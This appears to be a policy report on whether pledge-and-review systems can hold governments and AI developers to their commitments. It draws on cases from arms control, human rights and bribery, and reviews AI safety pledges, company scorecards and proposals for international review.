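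Georgia's 2018 exercise was a tougher test because Russia was alleging that a laboratory near Tbilisi, built with American money, was doing weapons research. Georgia invited experts from more than a dozen countries to visit the laboratory, and invited Russia too. The visit may have reassured the governments that took part, but Russia declined to come and went on making the allegation.

### When exposure encourages others to cheat

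In the cases so far, criticism has at worst failed or provoked the state it targeted. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe how exposing one violator can also lead other states to break the rule. They focus on nuclear non-proliferation and give two reasons. A government that thought nearly everyone was complying learns from the publicity that cheating is more common, and a neighbour's secret weapons programme is more frightening once it is certain. In earlier slides, Carnegie and Carson (2014) compared this to criminology research, in which telling people how common drug use or crime is can induce more of it.

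An invented example shows how far this could go. Ten governments have promised not to build a weapon. One will cheat whatever the others do. The second will cheat if it learns of one cheat, the third if it learns of two, and so on to the tenth. If the first violation stays secret, the other nine keep their promise. If monitors reveal that violation and each one after it, all ten eventually cheat, even though their preferences are the same as before.

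The result depends on nobody punishing the first government that cheats. If exposure brought sanctions heavy enough to deter the second government, the cheating would not spread, and publicity would protect the rule.

Carnegie and Carson argue that states trying to enforce a rule understand the danger of publicising violations and do so selectively. American policy on Israel's nuclear weapons seems to fit this argument. Declassified documents from 1969 show that the Nixon administration thought Israel either had a nuclear bomb or was close to having one. Officials concluded that it was important to keep the weapons secret, partly because of how Arab governments and the Soviet Union might react. A critic would call this ordinary favouritism towards an ally. This case alone cannot settle the question, because favouritism and concern for the treaty would both lead officials to stay silent.

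Saudi Arabia is an example of the second mechanism. In 2018 its crown prince said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. But exposure also did some good in Iran. After an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, inspectors visited it, and Iran suspended enrichment the next year under pressure from European governments, though it later resumed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to test statistically whether publicity has raised or lowered that number.

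The argument applies best to violations that would otherwise stay hidden, that endanger other parties, and that those parties would gain from copying. Torture has few of these features. A government does not become less safe because its neighbour beats prisoners, and the neighbour's record is usually known already. Bribery abroad comes closer, since exporters lose contracts to rivals who pay bribes. A secret decision to skip safety tests on an AI model would also come closer if competitors learned of it and concluded that only they were still delaying their releases.

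### What great powers responded to

Great powers have sometimes changed their conduct under criticism, even on matters close to their security. In each case, they also faced other pressure to change.

| Case | What changed | What the government faced besides criticism | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1995–96 | Stopped nuclear tests in the Pacific after six of a planned eight | Boycotts of French goods, and a test ban treaty close to completion | Its nuclear weapons |
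| China, 2007 | Pressed Sudan to admit UN peacekeepers to Darfur | A campaign to call the 2008 Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics" | Its oil interests in Sudan |
| China, 2014–16 | Detected theft from American companies fell | Criminal charges and threatened sanctions | Espionage for the state |
| China, 2018–19 | Admitted that camps existed in Xinjiang, then said everyone in them had "graduated" | American trade restrictions | Mass imprisonment through the courts |

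France is the clearest case of a great power giving something up, but it had always said these nuclear tests would be its last, and it got the data it needed to maintain its weapons without further explosions. The protests may have led it to carry out two fewer tests than planned.

Xinjiang is the hardest case to judge. In August 2018 members of the UN committee on racial discrimination asked China about reports that it was holding a million people in camps, and its delegation denied that the camps existed. Within two months the regional government had written "vocational training" centres into law. Journalists and researchers later found that some camps had closed, while courts in the region had sentenced very large numbers of people to long prison terms. Criticism seems to have made one form of detention too embarrassing to continue, but the change probably made little difference to many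 of the detainees' families.

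## Public review of AI pledges so far

None of the main AI safety pledges gives other governments a procedure for checking whether a signatory kept its word. Companies mostly report on themselves, and campaigners, academics and journalists investigate what they can from outside. These critics have found companies publishing safety information late or leaving too much out. In two cases, a company later moved closer to what its critics wanted, but the timing does not show that criticism was the reason.

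### What the pledges contain

| Pledge | Who signed or took part | What outsiders can observe | Who reviews it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Whether a company has published a safety framework | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| Hiroshima Process reports (first round in April 2025) | About 20 organisations | Their answers to a common questionnaire | The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them | Nothing stated |
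| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Whether auditors and review committees are in place on time | Auditors that the companies hire | Unknown |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six governments and ten companies | Whether a promised public repository exists | No named reviewer | Nothing stated |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Several large developers, though accounts differ on whether they signed | Very little | No named reviewer | Nothing stated |

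The Seoul commitments are the most demanding for companies. Each signatory promised to publish a framework that defines when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set these thresholds themselves, as they would under pledge and review, but there is no review process.

The deadline for the commitments was the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published frameworks around that time, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the final version in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. It is much harder to observe whether any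 of them would give up a profitable model, because the company usually runs the tests that determine whether it has reached its own threshold.

A company can also withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. In 2018 Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it dropped the commitment, citing competition. Wildeford thinks voluntary pledges may still have some legal force. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that most developers follow could become the standard for all of them, but only after someone is harmed and sues.

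The Hiroshima Process began as a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Reporting is voluntary, and organisations that take part answer questions on subjects including how they test for risks and handle incidents. The first group included Google, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Like the UN treaty system, the process collects reports, but it has no committee to review them.

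The White House accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has the firmest dates. The companies are to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of December, and to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile while nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a date. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes the document as a path towards self-regulation.

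Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A journalist could easily check next year whether the repository exists, but not whether a company's shutdown mechanism works.

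The Paris Call's wording on cooperation is weaker. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could meet that by holding one meeting and deciding against a mechanism, much as a state can satisfy a recommendation to "consider" a reform without adopting it.

The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer still. Under one of the ten, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the text, refers to people who contributed to it, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. The difference matters to critics because a company that only helped draft the principles,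 without signing them, can say it never made a promise.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Official pages differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

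The Canadian count is probably right. Stanciuc gave the same totals later on the day the Dutch page appeared. The next day, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. Takaichi had joined the meeting online and called for international cooperation, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), so the Dutch list may have counted a participant as a signatory. The text stayed open to new endorsements, so other governments may have joined since.

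The versions of the text also differ. The French government's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want urgent results. The Canadian version omits the word. No promise depends on it, but the omission is awkward in a document that critics are supposed to hold governments to.

### Scoring the companies

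In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored what each company had made public, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments. The average score was just over 50 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple, the last to join, lowest at 13 percent.

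Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measures how much evidence of compliance a company has published, so some of those companies may have had excellent security. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but the scores are still useful because reputational enforcement works poorly when nobody can check whether a promise was kept.

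Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, so their study can't show whether publishing the scores changed anything. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has graded some of the same companies repeatedly in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff gather public documents and survey the companies, and a panel of outside experts then assigns the grades.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
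|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |

Five of the six companies ended the year with a better grade than they started with. They may have improved because of the index, but the number of indicators also changed, from 42 in the first edition to 33 in the second and 35 in the third, as did the panel's membership. Zhipu's fall to an F and recovery within a year suggest that changes like these can move a grade. There was also no comparison group of similar, ungraded companies.

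The index covers much more than compliance, so a company could keep all its pledges and still get a D. For example, the experts also judge whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people, which few of the pledges require.

Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers better evidence that scoring can prompt disclosure. Developers averaged 37 points out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In the second round, the researchers asked 19 developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen took part, and in response to the request they each released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. But the average score fell to about 40 in 2025, when the criteria were stricter and the mix of companies was different. None of these scores shows whether a company made its models safer.

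### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a report on its safety tests. It published a short document on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was "experimental" and that it would publish the report once the model was generally available.

In late August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to provide safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

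Both sides could defend their positions because the Seoul text promises public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Nobody was responsible for deciding which reading was right. In the OECD's bribery reviews, by contrast, the other members can adopt a finding over the reviewed country's objections.

In November 2025 Google published a safety report alongside its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. This was close to what the letter had asked for, but Google had already published a safety document with the launch of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, four weeks before the letter. Journalists had been complaining since April, and PauseAI had protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, so earlier criticism could have influenced Google even if the letter did not.

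The law was also changing at the time. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In September, California passed a law that, from January 2026, required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Google would have had to prepare for both laws even if no member of Parliament had written to it. It is impossible to tell from the public dates which of these pressures mattered, though internal emails about the timing of the Gemini 3 report might show it.

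### METR and Anthropic's risk report

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic in 2026. After Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August, METR examined internal company data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because very rapid progress could leave little time to test each new model.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its review of the August report, METR said Anthropic had understated this speed-up.

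On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold that its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said this in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic made the admission within five days, but METR did not necessarily force it, because Anthropic gave a different reason from METR's. Anthropic's policy applies if it either observes or expects the speed-up. The company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models", and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore accept that it had crossed the threshold without accepting that the August report was wrong about the models it already had.

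Anthropic also held the data that METR used, so it could have made its decision before METR published anything. Its lawyers may have wanted the statement in the S-1 filing regardless of METR's criticism, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in an S-1. The criticism could have added to that pressure, since an omission is harder to defend after an outside evaluator has pointed it out. Dated drafts of the filing would help distinguish between these explanations.

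Even if METR prompted the statement, the change was in disclosure, and the statement alone does not show that Anthropic handled its models differently afterwards.

Access let METR make an estimate that scorers who rely on public documents could not have made. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust, as they do when the IMF holds confidential talks with a finance ministry.

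### Proposals for review among states

Governments are now discussing arrangements closer to the reviews they run in other fields. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact's effect will depend largely on whether those checks apply only to companies or also to the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

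The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. It works by consensus, so either could insist on weaker terms. The two countries have a modest precedent for reviewing each other there, having agreed in December 2013 to G20 peer reviews of their fossil fuel subsidies. The reviews finished in 2016. Each country listed its subsidies, and a team that included the other country, Germany and the OECD examined the list and published a report. Neither government had to abolish any subsidy on its list.

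Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. If negotiations over the compact are slow, they could delay a law that a British regulator could enforce.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to summarise research without prescribing policy. Examining whether particular governments or companies kept their promises would need a new mandate or a new body.

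Some governments already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris Call mentions as a way to make evaluation results easier to compare. So far the network has used these joint tests to improve methods. If it began using them to judge whether developers had kept their pledges, companies that now cooperate voluntarily might offer it less access.

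## Which conditions for effective review hold for frontier AI

Review seemed to change what governments did when several conditions held at once. Outsiders could observe the conduct and compare it with a clear standard. The government valued its critics, or an audience at home could use the criticism against it. Reviewers came back to check, and the government could not veto the follow-up. In some cases criticism also had a financial cost. The government usually had little to gain by breaking its promise. For frontier AI, review also has to be faster than the conduct it covers, a condition that hardly arose for prisons or bribery laws.

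No study has tested these eight conditions together, and the successful reviews met different ones. Britain passed the Bribery Act after a threat to its companies, for example, but no lender threatened New Zealand over its law on hitting children. The list is therefore a judgment based on a few cases, and in most of them the change had other causes too.

The ratings below are also judgments and reflect the situation in early December 2026. "Smaller AI states" means countries such as France, Canada and the United Kingdom, which have AI developers or testing institutes but do not lead the field.

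| Condition | United States | China | Smaller AI states | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the conduct | Partly | Barely | Partly | Partly |
| The standard is clear | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The target values its critics | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Often |
| A home audience can act | Yes, but it is divided | Barely | Yes | Partly |
| The target can't veto follow-up | No | No | Possibly | Only where a law requires it |
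| Criticism has a financial cost | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| A breach brings only a modest gain | No | No | Often | No |
| Review is faster than the conduct | No | No | No | Rarely |

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but it is much harder to see how the company tested it first. Wang and colleagues gave nearly every company credit for saying which uses of its models were inappropriate, but gave only five of 16 credit for reporting safety evaluations. A company can write a list of forbidden uses with little effort and without revealing anything about the model.

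Computing power is easier to monitor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research describing it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Reviewers could therefore check a promise to limit the size of a training run more easily than a promise to test a model carefully. China gets a lower rating than the United States because journalists and campaigners there have less freedom to publish what they find.

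The standards are unclear partly because the science of testing models is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test's prompts can significantly change a model's results. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think tests can certify a model as safe. So a critic may be able to show that a company skipped a test, but will struggle to show that it released a model that was too dangerous.

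The two leading states have also promised very little that anyone could review. Neither signed the Paris Call. The United States is leaving developers to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has also opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. China has rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but these apply to companies and are not promises to other governments.

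### Who could make criticism count

Smaller AI states have the most reason to care about a bad review. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A government that had asked for oversight would be embarrassed to fail its own review. But these countries build few of the most capable models, so review would probably have the most effect on the states that need it least. Climate specialists expected the same pattern from naming and shaming.

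The United States cares at least a little about what others think. Stanciuc reported that its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris Call meeting. China might take criticism from a UN body more seriously than criticism from Washington. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and many Chinese research institutes, calls for AI governance centred on the UN. However, China has rejected calls to act on the UN's findings about Xinjiang, so support for a UN framework doesn't guarantee that China would accept the UN's judgments.

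Americans can vote, sue and campaign over AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Chinese citizens have fewer ways to put pressure on their government, and state media choose much of the foreign criticism that reaches them. Companies answer to customers, staff and investors, though it is unclear how many customers would leave a developer over a late safety report.

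The remaining weaknesses are about what happens after the criticism. The OECD bribery group can overrule the country under review, but no AI body has that power. A developer can usually turn away an outside evaluator, and under the White House accord the companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too much might lose the next contract. Criticism could cost a company sales or lead to a lawsuit. Other countries would find it much harder to penalize the United States or China, because they depend on both for trade and technology.

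Both leading states also have a lot to gain from a breach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States delayed a release by two months for safety tests while Chinese developers kept working, it would give up more than a quarter of that lead.

### Slow reviews of fast releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, about eight months later. A company on that schedule would release six or seven models between one Universal Periodic Review and the next, and three between two rounds of climate reporting. By the time reviewers discovered that the company had skipped tests on the first model, it might already have withdrawn that model.

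Researchers who propose AI treaties disagree about how often to revise the rules. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to revise the limit on computing power, while Heim and Koessler think such thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Good evidence also takes time, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that scientific assessments built on peer-reviewed research leave out the newest information, which developers keep to themselves.

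Governments have been slow to coordinate even when the harm was obvious. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, countries responded at different times, and Grok could still produce them for users in some places. Just Security attributes this more to a lack of diplomatic channels for a fast joint response than to a lack of political will.

Some conduct changes slowly enough for ordinary review. A company's whistleblowing channel or its rules for stopping a release may last for years, so examiners could review them annually. The FATF updates its lists three times a year, which suggests that an international body can publish findings quickly once it has done the slower evaluation.

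### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a party gains G by breaking its pledge, and critics expose the breach with probability p. If they do, the criticism costs the party L, but it also gains B in support from people who like to see it defy outsiders. On average, the party does better to keep its pledge if

p × (L − B) > G

The left side is the deterrent. With invented values of p = 0.5, L = 10 and B = 2, the deterrent is 4, which is enough if the gain from a breach is 3. If the gain is 30, even certain exposure is not enough, because it raises the deterrent only to 8. If the chance of exposure stays at 0.5, the loss from criticism would have to exceed 62, more than six times its original value.

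Audits and inspections raise p, the chance that a breach is exposed. This helps most when the deterrent is only slightly too small to prevent a breach. It can make matters worse if a state gains more from defying criticism than it loses from being criticized. If B were 12 in the example, a higher p would make a breach more attractive.

Mistaken accusations weaken the deterrent as well. Suppose a party that keeps its pledge still has a 20 percent chance of being accused of breaking it, and a false accusation does as much damage as a correct one. Breaking the pledge then raises the chance of accusation only from 20 to 50 percent, so the deterrent falls to (0.5 − 0.2) × 8 = 2.4, less than the gain of 3. This is a serious problem for AI, where tests are unreliable and two evaluators might honestly disagree about the same model.

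The formula can't give a real forecast, because nobody can measure embarrassment and military advantage on the same scale. It also leaves out how the gain from a breach depends on what rivals do, since a party that expects others to cheat has more to lose by waiting. And it treats a government as one person, although a safety regulator may welcome a critical report that the defence ministry resents.

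Governments can also dispute accusations. Morse and Pratt (2022) propose in *Strategies of Contestation* that leaders accused of violating international law do so to protect their image at home, including their reputation for morality and competence. A government accused of allowing an untested release might say that the pledge did not cover that model, which would reduce L without changing the government's conduct.

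Finally, the model takes the pledge as given. A party that writes its own pledge can promise so little that G is close to zero, and the formula would count this as a success. The model also leaves out learning, which seemed to achieve more than shame in several of the regimes.

### Arguments for and against reviewing AI pledges

Reviewers of AI would have few actors to watch. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, points out that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control frontier development, whereas many countries emit greenhouse gases. A small staff could examine every major release. But a single refusal would leave a much larger gap than in a system with 190 members.

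Supporters can also point to a shared fear of accidents. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, argues in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty that nobody has an interest in building superhuman machines that go rogue. The signatories of the Paris text published by the Government of the Netherlands agreed that no state or company could manage all the risks alone.

In the deterrence model, this fear reduces the gain from a breach. Suppose the gain is 30, but the party believes that skipping the tests creates a 10 percent chance of an accident in which it would lose 280. Its expected gain falls to 2, so the original deterrent of 4 is enough. A review that convinced governments of the danger might therefore do more good than one that embarrassed them. But the fear is far from universal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature survey,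 notes that AI risks have produced no international consensus like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

The opposing case rests on rivalry, secrecy and military value. Finke argues that if great powers cannot halt each other's AI development, avoiding damage to their reputation would be their main reason to keep an agreement. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. Enforcement would then depend mostly on reputation, in a field where reputational enforcement has its weakest record.

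Stronger checks would create their own problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a binding ban. But it acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors see how its models work.

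The case for review is strongest for companies and commercial models, and the strongest objections concern military projects. A review could exclude military projects, but a government could then avoid scrutiny by calling a project military.

### Should AI have its own Paris Agreement?

Several writers want to model AI governance on the Paris climate agreement. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) argues that governments are too divided to accept a binding global treaty, and proposes voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals. It adds that governments would need to phase the system in, make allowances for developing countries and offer technical help. These steps would help governments that want to comply but lack the means, but would do little about unwilling ones.

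Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a stricter system in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. It would combine regularly updated commitments with common definitions, mandatory incident reports, independent tests and political bodies that can impose consequences. The Paris Agreement has no such penalties, so her proposal is closer to the position of that agreement's critics than the article's title suggests.

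Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more cautious. It says that letting countries choose their own targets probably widened participation but also allowed weak pledges and free-riding, and that states may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports a finding more favourable to pledge and review. In the survey of climate specialists by Dannenberg and colleagues, the boldest pledges were also the most credible, which surprised the researchers. But this may be because countries with strong institutions both make bolder pledges and keep them.

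Perlo rejects the Paris model. He notes that governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach an agreement whose main emissions targets are not binding. He wants governments to start drafting enforceable AI rules before scientists agree on the risks. However, his own account of the earlier Kyoto Protocol shows the difficulty with binding rules. The protocol set binding emissions targets, but the United States never ratified it and emissions kept rising.

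*What AI governance can learn from climate* blames part of the Paris Agreement's failure on the fact that countries could leave without penalty. It favors the model of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI. An international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This could put real pressure on a small country. But if the United States stayed out, members would have to give up many of the best models, and some would probably leave instead.

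Governments could sensibly copy the Paris Agreement's wide membership and regular reports, but they should not copy its ban on judging pledges, because AI developers and their governments have strong incentives to set themselves easy targets.

### A design that fits the evidence

A dozen governments could set up a review for themselves and for the companies that want to sell AI in their countries. They would begin with a few promises that an outsider can check, such as publishing test results on the day of release and reporting serious incidents within a week. Clear promises make breaches harder to dispute. But a short list leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, and companies may do little beyond what it requires.

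Each major release would start a technical review, due within perhaps 30 days, while a slower annual review covered company policies and the work of regulators. This would solve most of the timing problem, but the evaluators would need permanent staff and would miss things under time pressure. A common fund would pay the evaluators, so no company could drop one for being too strict. Governments would then have to agree on who contributes to the fund.

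Specialists would do the testing. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to give routine tests to private auditors, and tests that need access to a model's inner workings to public bodies with security clearance. A public institute may be able to do the deeper tests only on developers in its own country, so other governments would have to accept its results. Those governments might suspect the institute of protecting a national champion. Letting a second country's experts take part would reassure them but increase the risk of leaks.

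For each promise, the reviewers would publish a short finding that the company or government had kept it, partly kept it or broken it. They would keep the sensitive evidence confidential, so the public would have to trust them about the details. As in the OECD bribery group, members could adopt a finding over the objections of the party under review. They would check again six months later. This feature is probably the most valuable for follow-up and the most likely to keep powerful governments away.

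To limit backlash, criticism should name the company and the specific act and, where possible, come from neutral experts or allies. But the wording could become so mild that nobody notices the criticism.

Members could also refuse to buy models for public services unless the developer had a recent favourable finding. This would give companies a financial reason to cooperate, but hospitals and schools could lose access to useful tools. A large developer might decide that the lost contracts were worth less than an early release.

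The United States and China would probably reject much of this. Reviewers could still reach some American developers through the companies' own promises, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call when the US government did not. These companies also want foreign customers. But the US government could forbid them to show outsiders anything it considered important to national security, and a review of Chinese developers would need the Chinese government's permission from the start.
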